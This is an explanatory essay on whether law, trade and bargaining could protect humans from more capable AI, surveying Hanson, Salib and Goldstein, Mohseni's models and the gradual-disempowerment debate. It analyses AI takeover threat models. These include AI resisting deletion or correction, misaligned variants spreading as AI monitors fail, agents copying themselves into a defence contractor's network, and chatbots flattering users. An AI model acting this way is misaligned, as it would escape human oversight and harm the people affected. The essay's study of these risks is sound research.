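People whose work the state no longer needs could still own property. Some writers therefore hope that humans can live safely beside more capable machines, even ones with very different aims, as long as both obey the same law and gain from trade. Such an order would not require alignment, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, but the law would have to keep binding machines after people had lost the power to enforce it.

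### Shared law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to live in. Someone who had to emigrate would want good products at low prices and little fear of theft or violence. They would not look for short, stupid and sickly neighbours, or consult surveys of what the locals value. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way and, while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, should prefer able, law-abiding trading partners. What the robots want hardly matters, he argues, if they get it mainly through trade.

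Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell, and their position will be like that of someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees live on what they own and mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson expects humans' "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world. This works if the robots use the same law that protects humans to keep the peace among themselves, because they then have their own reasons to maintain it.

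Real retirees have more protection than that, because they vote and have children who would object if somebody robbed them. The judges and police officers who guard their savings also expect to retire one day, whereas machines would not expect to become human.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, considers when a powerful machine would take a person's property. At first glance, theft is worthwhile when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the person could produce with it. Cheap and efficient AI makes theft more attractive, because the machine that replaces the owner can use the same resources better. The law would have to make theft costly enough to cancel that advantage. The writer had doubted that the law could do this against an AI far more powerful than humans, but came to agree partly with Hanson.

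### Why machines might need rights

Current law gives AI systems nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI is its owner's property, and that an owner whose system shares 40% of the owner's goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. A capable AI could foresee this and resist. Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing, so both attack and each gets 1,000 rather than 3,000.

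A legal right not to be deleted would be an unreliable way to avoid conflict. It transfers value from humans to the AI, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it later. It also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, for example, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

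Trade makes both sides richer, so Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts can enforce that contract, but a contract not to start a war would be worthless because no court would be left to punish the winner. In their model, each side earns 3 from every exchange, so 1,667 exchanges earn each side 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would.

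That sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would in general only raise the number of exchanges required, but this is true only if the traders are very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction *β* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *β*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *β* is above 0.9994. With *β* at 0.999, infinitely many exchanges are worth only 3,000. The exact threshold means little, because the payoffs are invented and machines might trade many times a second, but impatience could make the scheme fail however many exchanges were possible.

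The game must also have no known last round. If an AI could foresee when it would stop needing humans, it would have a reason to attack then, and humans who also foresaw this would have a reason to attack earlier. Even in the best case, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to trade.

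Proponents of this view find support in relations between human groups. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, both sides in these cases were human, and neither was close to developing a cheap replacement for the other.

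Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights for the first AI systems that have aims of their own but cannot take over the world. An AI with these rights that wanted only to make paperclips could buy and manufacture them legally. If it stole instead, it would risk being switched off and making no more. It would also have less reason to hide what it wanted. A critic in the comments replied that the same AI might get even more paperclips by owning property and secretly releasing a pandemic. The critic added that negotiating a deal, the usual remedy for conflict, would be extortion in this case.

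Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs some rights, but not the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. The rights would come with duties. An AI might have to disclose how it uses its computing power, and penalties would depend on how much a violation would help it become ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself. Their argument covers a wide middle range of systems. They think this range could include some superintelligent ones, because humans may have something to sell them for a long time.

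### What people could still sell

The argument that humans will have something to sell relies on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a task at a lower *opportunity cost* than somebody else, meaning that one gives up less valuable work to do it. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. Hiring the human and using the computing power for engineering still makes sense, because together they produce $2,200, more than anyone can get by using the AI as the doctor. Smith argues that making AI more abundant does not remove the need to choose how to use it, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for it.

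The example depends on a limit that applies to machines but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, because people do not need chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If chips are its scarcest resource, it may pay people to maintain its servers. If energy is the scarcest, it will maintain them itself, because it can do so with less energy than a human body uses. Its best course may then be to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

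Smith accepts this exception and illustrates it with horses. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made it unprofitable to spend city land and human effort on keeping them. He thinks the high cost of chip factories makes it unlikely that energy will be the only limit on AI. When he republished the essay two years later, he described it as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. Human security would then depend on governments being willing and able to limit the machines or their owners.

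Comparative advantage also does not guarantee secure jobs. The essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out that it does not determine how high wages are, how many jobs exist or who gets the gains. Steve Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that the concept depends on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. Smith's doctor could have a comparative advantage in medicine and still be unable to afford food.

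### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

Avoiding war does not guarantee humans good terms. Salib and Goldstein consider a war between humans and an AI that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side would be equally likely to win. Fighting is then worth 40% of the resources to each side, and both prefer a peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 76% to the AI and 4% to humans. Humans would do better to accept any offer above 4% than to fight, so a peaceful and rational settlement could leave them with little more than that.

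In bargaining theory, a party's *disagreement point* is what it gets if talks fail. The payoffs from fighting played this role in Przeworski's model of elections. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. A later version weights the gains by each side's bargaining power, which can come from patience or speed. Each party gets at least its disagreement point, but this may be less than it had before the parties met.

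*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model on that distinction. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would have been without each other. By this stricter standard, a deal can be better than conflict for humans without being mutualism. Failing the standard need not be a catastrophe, since people could be a little poorer than before AI and still be safe and free.

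### Exchange with an AI that does not care

Mohseni divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share *x*, and the AI, which gets the rest. Human welfare is *u*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.632. AI raises *s*, so people need fewer resources to live as well as before. The share that restores their old welfare is *x*<sub>h</sub> = 1/*s*. If AI makes resources in human hands 10 times as productive, *x*<sub>h</sub> is 1/10.

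The AI's capability *κ* is how much of its own goal it can produce from a unit of resources. The AI reaches full productivity only if humans get at least a share *x̄*, which sustains the labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. If humans get less, the AI produces a fraction *θ* as much from the same resources. This fraction is the AI's independence, which is 0 if it can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

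An AI that cares only about its own goal compares two options. It can keep all the resources and produce *κθ*, or it can give humans a large enough share *x* and produce *κ*(1 − *x*). Giving pays only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so the AI will never willingly give up more than 1 − *θ*. Humans must get more than *x*<sub>h</sub> to be better off than before, and at least *x̄* to keep working. Exchange alone can therefore benefit both sides only if

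*θ* < 1 − max(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *x̄*).

Capability cancels out of this condition, because a more capable AI gains more both from cooperating and from acting alone. With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.1 and *x̄* at 0.05, exchange can work until *θ* reaches 0.9, when machines could produce 90% as much without people as with them. Comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so that *θ* is below 1. For exchange to work, what people add must also be worth more than the resources they need.

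Meeting the condition makes a deal that is good for humans possible, but an AI with strong bargaining power may still refuse to offer one. Mohseni shows that as the AI's bargaining power becomes complete, it gives humans only enough to keep them working, or their disagreement payoff if that is higher. Suppose humans would lose half their old welfare if talks failed, leaving them with 0.316, and the working share is 0.05. With *s* at 10, they end up with 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.393. They are more than a third worse off than before AI, even if the AI cannot function without them.

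Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The condition for exchange held in 62.3% of them, but exchange left both sides better off in only 36.8%, because the AI bargained too hard in the other cases where the condition held. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities.

### How much alignment would be enough

When *θ* reaches 1, every resource that humans keep is a loss to an AI that cares only about its own goal. Humans who also cannot threaten the AI stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment by a number *α* between 0 and 1. The AI acts to maximise (1 − *α*) times its own output plus *α* times human welfare. "Care" here describes how the AI behaves, whether or not it has feelings.

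To restore old human welfare, the AI must give up *κx*<sub>h</sub> of its own output, and humans gain 0.632 compared with having nothing. The gift is worthwhile to the AI only if 0.632*α* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx*<sub>h</sub>. The required alignment is therefore at least

*κx*<sub>h</sub> / (*κx*<sub>h</sub> + 0.632).

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power must be even more aligned, because it stops giving once an extra unit of resources is worth more to it than to humans. The alignment threshold in that case is *κ*/(*κ* + *s*/*e*).

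| Capability *κ* | Human productivity *s* | Share needed *x*<sub>h</sub> | Alignment needed under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | at least 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | at least 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | at least 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | at least 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the last row, human productivity has risen in step with the AI's capability, so the requirement is the same as in the first row. No engineer could test whether a real system scores 0.61, because the number depends on the units used to measure human welfare and machine output. Only the trend matters, and it depends on whether machines find new uses for resources faster than people learn to live on less.

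### Machines with limited wants

The rising requirement in the table depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI compared with its value to humans. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but an AI might have a goal that it can finish. When Mohseni ran the same parameter combinations with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, none required an alignment of 0.9 or more. Where the AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could do people great harm, the median requirement was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for insatiable goals.

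Enough economic growth might also let a tiny part of the economy support everyone in comfort, as in the last row of the table. Mohseni agrees but replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. If *x*<sub>h</sub> could never fall below 0.01, an AI with a capability of 10,000 would again need an alignment of at least 0.99. The small size of the share is also no reason for an AI to provide it if the AI doesn't care about people at all.

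Mohseni credits Barnett with the argument that an AI that does not need humans also has less reason to harm them. People who want only to consume need few resources, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have. Mohseni accepts this for such people. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to resist. If the AI has all the bargaining power and its goal is fully satisfied, its alignment (how much it cares about people) must be at least *ρ*/(*ρ* + *c*), where *c* is the weight that people put on control and *ρ* is the chance that they use it to correct the AI. If both are 0.5, the minimum is also 0.5. The minimum does not rise with the AI's capability, but it rises with *ρ*, so an AI must care more about people if they are more likely to correct it.

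An AI that needed nothing from humans might also leave them alone. If it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have, a failure to reach a deal would leave them as well off as before. Mohseni accepts this too, although the relationship would no longer be mutualism. Humans could still lose out if the AI wanted the same land, energy or materials. It could outbid them without attacking anyone, as in the energy exception Smith describes.

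### Promises made while people still have leverage

Humans and AI might both gain from a more capable and independent AI if humans could be sure of their share afterwards. But an AI about to become stronger cannot easily promise to keep today's terms. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, humans can halt development and keep the current deal, or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect less from the second deal than from the first, even when another way of dividing the gains would have made both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself to such a division in advance, humans would halt only when continuing could not benefit both sides.

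Partial alignment can make this problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, humans halt wastefully in 65% of later situations if the AI does not care about them at all, but in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. The more aligned AI gives them a better first deal, so they have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear only once alignment passes about 0.995.

The model treats humanity as a single actor deciding whether to halt AI development. In practice, rival companies and states would have to agree to halt, and any of them might gain by continuing alone. A binding promise is also hard to arrange, because the party it binds may later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore wants people to develop ways to bind AI while they can still halt its development.

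### Many machines instead of one

Mohseni, like Salib and Goldstein, starts by treating AI as a single party. Competition among several AI systems would help humans, but only up to a point. If two AIs bid for human cooperation, they raise the human share to 1 − *θ*, where the winner gains nothing from winning. At an independence of 0.95, they would bid at most 5% of resources, half of what people need when *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.1. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might not compete at all.

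Another problem is that the members of a population of AIs may change. In Mohseni's model, an aligned variant leaves humans a share *x*<sub>a</sub> of its resources, while a misaligned variant keeps everything for its own goal. If variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, the misaligned ones spread unless somebody punishes them. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, misaligned variants still spread whenever *σq* is smaller than *x*<sub>a</sub>. For example, if aligned variants give humans a tenth of their resources and the penalty is half a variant's resources, monitors must catch at least one in five misaligned variants to prevent this.

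If the monitors are AIs from the same population, their detection rate falls as misalignment spreads, from *q*<sub>0</sub> when all of them are aligned to *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *z*) when a share *z* is misaligned. Misaligned variants take over once *z* passes a tipping point of 1 − *x*<sub>a</sub>/(*σq*<sub>0</sub>). With the same penalty and gift, the tipping point is 75% if the monitors initially catch 80% of offenders, but only 20% if they initially catch 25%. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

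This result holds only if the systems that keep the most resources grow the fastest. Developers today decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire, and customers can leave a system that cheats them. Both count as punishment in the model, and they could keep aligned systems ahead as long as people make those choices and can recognise misalignment.

Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' systems, and the household ends up illegally using a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate actors there were.

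Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and lose its money in court. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since a mistake could lose them the resources they need. The scheme could make *σ* and *q* large enough to deter if machines could not easily get computing power outside it.

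### Who would keep leverage

Even if an AI depends on humans in general, that does not protect each human. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the work. A group keeps its leverage only if nobody else can supply the same thing, or if all the suppliers bargain together, as workers in a union do.

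In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing power and supply chain on which the AI depends. Even if the AI is not aligned at all, these people stay better off than before AI until it is 92% independent. To stay better off, the rest need an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is only half independent. Most of the gap comes from assuming that ordinary people bargain less effectively and lose more in a conflict. If they had the small group's advantages, they would need no alignment at that stage. But the assumption is reasonable for people who can easily replace one another. Average human welfare could look good while most people were worse off.

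Control of chips and data centres could therefore give a group of humans leverage over AI while leaving most people with none. Most people would then depend on how that group treated them, much as they would in Hanson's retirement scenario if a few people owned nearly all the assets.

### Whether the law would still bind

A legal system can protect a weak party by penalizing anyone who robs it. Mohseni represents this penalty as *γ*, the share of the AI's maximum output that it would lose if bargaining failed. Humans can then stay as well off as before only if *x*<sub>h</sub> is below 1 − *θ* + *γ*. At full independence, with *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.1, the threatened loss must exceed a tenth of everything the AI could produce. If humans could destroy 2 units of output, an AI with a capability of 10 would lose a fifth of its total, but one with a capability of 1,000 would lose only a five-hundredth.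 To keep such threats serious, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt machines much more than people, though the system would be an obvious target for any AI that meant to attack.

Mohseni objects to legal solutions in general because somebody must enforce the law. If another AI enforces it, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. If a constraint inside each machine makes it obey, the constraint is a form of alignment. This is a strong objection to relying on law alone, but Mohseni gives too little attention to Hanson's suggestion that machines would maintain the law for their own sake. Machines might differ greatly in ability, and each generation would soon be weaker than its successors, so older systems would have reason to support a rule that protects the property of the weak.

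Such a rule could still leave humans out. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. The seizures continued even though they plainly damaged commerce. A court run by machines could likewise protect the property of every obsolete AI and still refuse to recognise human property rights.

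## The view that people lose influence without any breakdown

People's property is only as safe as the institutions that protect it, and those institutions could stop serving people even if nobody attacked them. This danger is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could happen even if each AI system did what it was told.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as to AI systems, and they call a society aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think present-day societies are fairly well aligned, despite many failures, but that this alignment is neither automatic nor secure.

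### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that institutions stay aligned with human interests. *Explicit control* consists of deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. *Implicit alignment* occurs even when nobody is trying to influence institutions, because they depend on human work and thought. For example, a customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because somebody needs the customer's work.

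In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If machines did the work, people would have less influence as both workers and consumers. A strike would not hurt an employer with no human staff, and a boycott by people with little income would cost a company little.

| | Explicit control | Implicit alignment | What could weaken both |
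|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People strike, boycott and choose what to buy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for what firms sell | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions |
| **Culture** | People criticise, teach and moderate content | Ideas need human followers, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another |
| **State** | People vote, petition and protest | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI profits fund the state, and machines police and administer it |

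Every society so far has had implicit alignment, so it is easy to overlook, and nobody can measure how much of people's good treatment has depended on it. Moral conviction, habit and law may explain much of that treatment. If they would survive even when institutions no longer depended on people, the argument is weaker.

### How machines would take over

In the economy, competition penalises companies that have a person check every decision. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical corporate board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Nobody forces the directors to follow the AI's advice, but they have good reason not to overrule it again.

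The replacement of workers can begin before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take and firms stop teaching the skills. The money that would have paid for training goes into AI instead, so the machines improve while the supply of skilled people declines. The law may add to the pressure to replace workers, because employers must pay social contributions and minimum wages for people but have few equivalent duties when they use AI.

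Early experience of this process could mislead people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. In that first period, many people who adopt AI will gain influence over those who do not, and will have little reason to think that they could lose influence next.

Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting human weaknesses. But even the most harmful ideology has needed living followers, and communities it damaged badly enough tended to lose out to others. An ideology that AI systems could preserve and spread would not have this limit.

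A small early example of machines helping people to spread a cultural pattern is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating. Nobody has yet documented a pattern that spreads among machines after people have lost interest.

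In government, politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Each use could improve their work. But if machines drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law might become too complex for anyone to follow without AI. An oversight board could still meet and ask questions, but it would depend on AI to explain the answers. Governments that refused to delegate would risk falling behind rival states in administration, economic planning and defence.

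### Why the losses might reinforce one another

One part of society can normally correct another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence can also spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win favourable laws and public support, which would increase those profits further.

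Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If machines took people's jobs, the state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. This would give the state more leverage over citizens and less reason to heed them. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people who work in one field often assume that another will solve the problem. Economists rely on the state to redistribute, and people who worry about the state rely on culture or democratic institutions to restrain it.

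Reinforcement between the economy, culture and state does not explain why people's influence would start to decline. If all three start out reasonably well aligned, they could also keep one another aligned. The argument therefore depends on competition to start the decline, and on that competition being stronger than people's wish to stay in charge.

### The incentives of the powerful

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by looking at the incentives of states and companies. They think powerful actors invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their power through elections or revolt. AI that replaces human labour would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that afflicts many *rentier states*, which get most of their income from a resource such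 as oil and little from taxes on their people's work.

"The Intelligence Curse" argues that AI would weaken a government's reasons to invest in its people even more than oil wealth does under the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and rulers still need people to extract it and run the government. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. A preference for human workers in some roles would not be enough to prevent this. Parents may want human teachers, for example, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

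The second reason for investing in people would remain wherever elections still decided who governs. Drago and Laine accept this and treat a strong democracy as the most likely way to escape the curse. Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their citizens, so the incentive does not determine the outcome.

The two accounts also differ about who loses influence. Drago and Laine expect people who own AI or run governments to stay powerful, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even presidents and chief executives may end up unable to direct the institutions they formally lead.

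OpenAI has since hired a Strategic Futures team to study how a free society could keep individual rights as AI transforms it. Dean Ball launched the team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that political power has always rested on the labour of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but that rulers may soon be able to use autonomous weapons and automated offices instead, and collect their revenue from data centres. He warns that people could then begin to lose their power even while they continued to vote.

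Ball borrows James Madison's idea that written guarantees, or "parchment barriers", cannot restrain power on their own, and wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. But Ball rejects the most radical decentralisation because it might let any malicious person harm millions. Ball also wants high-stakes AI actions that affect bystanders to be traceable to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation.

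A balance of power might not include ordinary people. Several AI companies and government agencies could hold one another in check while citizens had nothing that any of them needed. Such a balance would also have to restrain OpenAI.

### How a disempowered society could look stable

Few of the usual signs of instability would reveal this loss of influence. Economic output could rise quickly while a growing share of it consisted of data centres and computations that served no human purpose. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could take place on schedule and parties could alternate in office. Djuve and colleagues would not record a regime breakdown as long as the rules for choosing leaders still operated, even if those leaders had little power to change anything.

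Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*. People may be richer than today, but they control less and less of what happens. They compare this with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy and the state seem to perform well.

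An absence of protest might not mean that people were content. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict protests and stop them early. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that governments would have a reason to crack down because more people would have time to protest. Most people today are too busy working to block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had no job and could use AI to organise, Duvenaud thinks a government that allowed today's forms of protest would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move freely, because they would not need people to get to work.

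Even if people lose influence without a breakdown, there may be a period of turbulence, followed by repression that restores order. A count of riots would reflect the turbulence, but it would fall once the repression began, making the repression look like an improvement.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly. Economists could track the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and measure AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital. Political scientists could measure how complex laws have become and how well voting still changes policy. None of these measures has an agreed danger level, and a complex law may be a good one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that any score depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter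 and whose interests count.

### Whether human owners would stay in control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could also tax them. Human owners would then still control most spending, including spending on culture.

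Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is weak protection when the sources of wealth change quickly. Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Davidson answered that people could have AI systems find good investments for them. A co-author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But another commenter noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules help explain how wealth could become concentrated among a few humans, as Davidson expects.

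The security of property is a more serious problem. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), a reply to economists, Kulveit observes that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or company runs, and that enforcing it ultimately depends on force. As Davidson says, this is already true. But somebody who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, while an owner in a fully automated economy would have no wages to fall back on.

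### Whom an aligned adviser would serve

Davidson's other main argument is that aligned AI would warn people that they were losing influence. So few countries and companies lead in AI that the people in charge of them could coordinate. If truthful AI advisers told them that competition would soon leave them without power, they would have strong reason to stop competing. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

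Kulveit asks whom the advisers would be aligned to. A powerful AI system is likely to come from a large company or a government, and it may serve that institution rather than any person in it. If the American government's AI served the state in general, elected officials might do little more than approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the republic would turn into a personal dictatorship. Kulveit compares the first case to the British monarchy, where the tax office still collects revenue in the king's name but the king has little say in how it is raised or spent.

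A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison. British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and opponents drove James II from the throne. Later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. This history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere than a gradual drift. It does still show that a title can last long after its holders lose their power.

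Davidson also asks why leaders would not notice they were losing control and change the AI's goals. One of the co-authors replied that some might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI could do as it pleased. Others would have to accept similar deals to keep up. The co-author also expects safe systems to perform worse than unsafe ones, so competition might prevent people from using a solution to alignment even after somebody found it.

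Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit considers a system aligned in the ordinary sense if it does roughly what its developer wants and approves. Davidson means a system that tells its users the truth and represents their interests. A chatbot that flatters its users to keep them subscribed could meet the first standard but not the second.

Davidson bases the most persuasive version of the story on a gap of this kind. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of states compete to sell and use AI that does not seek power but is still somewhat misaligned. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI become a minority, and everyone else takes their warnings as an attack. In the end, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that spend more than 99% of the value on the systems' own ends.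 Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected but still not very likely, partly because millions of AI researchers could work on improving alignment in the meantime.

Honest advisers would most help people who could act on the advice. A president who heard the warning might be able to slow the process down, but an unemployed citizen who heard an equally accurate one might have no way to use it. Davidson's objections therefore give more reason to expect that humanity as a whole will keep its influence than that most individuals will keep theirs.

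### Whether people would resist in time

Most people have one important way to act now, which is to vote. Arbel and colleagues argue that humans will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its profits, and that political disempowerment calls for political remedies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that legislatures must pass taxes on AI before governments start to depend on AI revenue and lose their incentive to look after citizens.

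Davidson suggests a way to make such a law depend less on later goodwill. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would then have their own income and would not need to win redistribution again every year. They would still need the state to protect their investments, but a government might find it harder to confiscate millions of accounts than to let a benefit lapse.

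Duvenaud doubts that elections would produce effective laws. Every candidate might promise to protect human jobs, and voters might punish each failure, but no government would have a workable way to slow automation while its rivals continued. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to cost money, which gives companies a reason to evade them. If only some countries adopted the limits, the richest economies might be those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. This argument is strong against one country banning AI from most work but weaker against taxing profits, because a country can tax an automated firm without making it employ people.

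In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to combine against people. Societies rarely unite to exploit one person, even though that person would have almost no bargaining power if they did. Chinese and American AI systems seem unlikely to cooperate much, and cheap copies of leading models may spread ownership widely. Cowen therefore considers permanent "checks and balances" much more likely.

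Kulveit and colleagues describe separate firms and governments each replacing people for their own reasons, with competition between them speeding this up, so their argument does not depend on collusion. The lone individual in Cowen's argument is also protected partly by belonging to a large group that employers and governments need. The point about ownership is stronger, since wide ownership of capable AI would give many people something to bargain with.

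People might also fight back. The sociologist Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but almost none that would slow it down. Jedlička lists cases in which people resisted new technology, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier protesters. They could face a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on the technology.

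Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less plausible. The most serious disruption might come before superhuman AI arrives, from people acting on the expectation that it will. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

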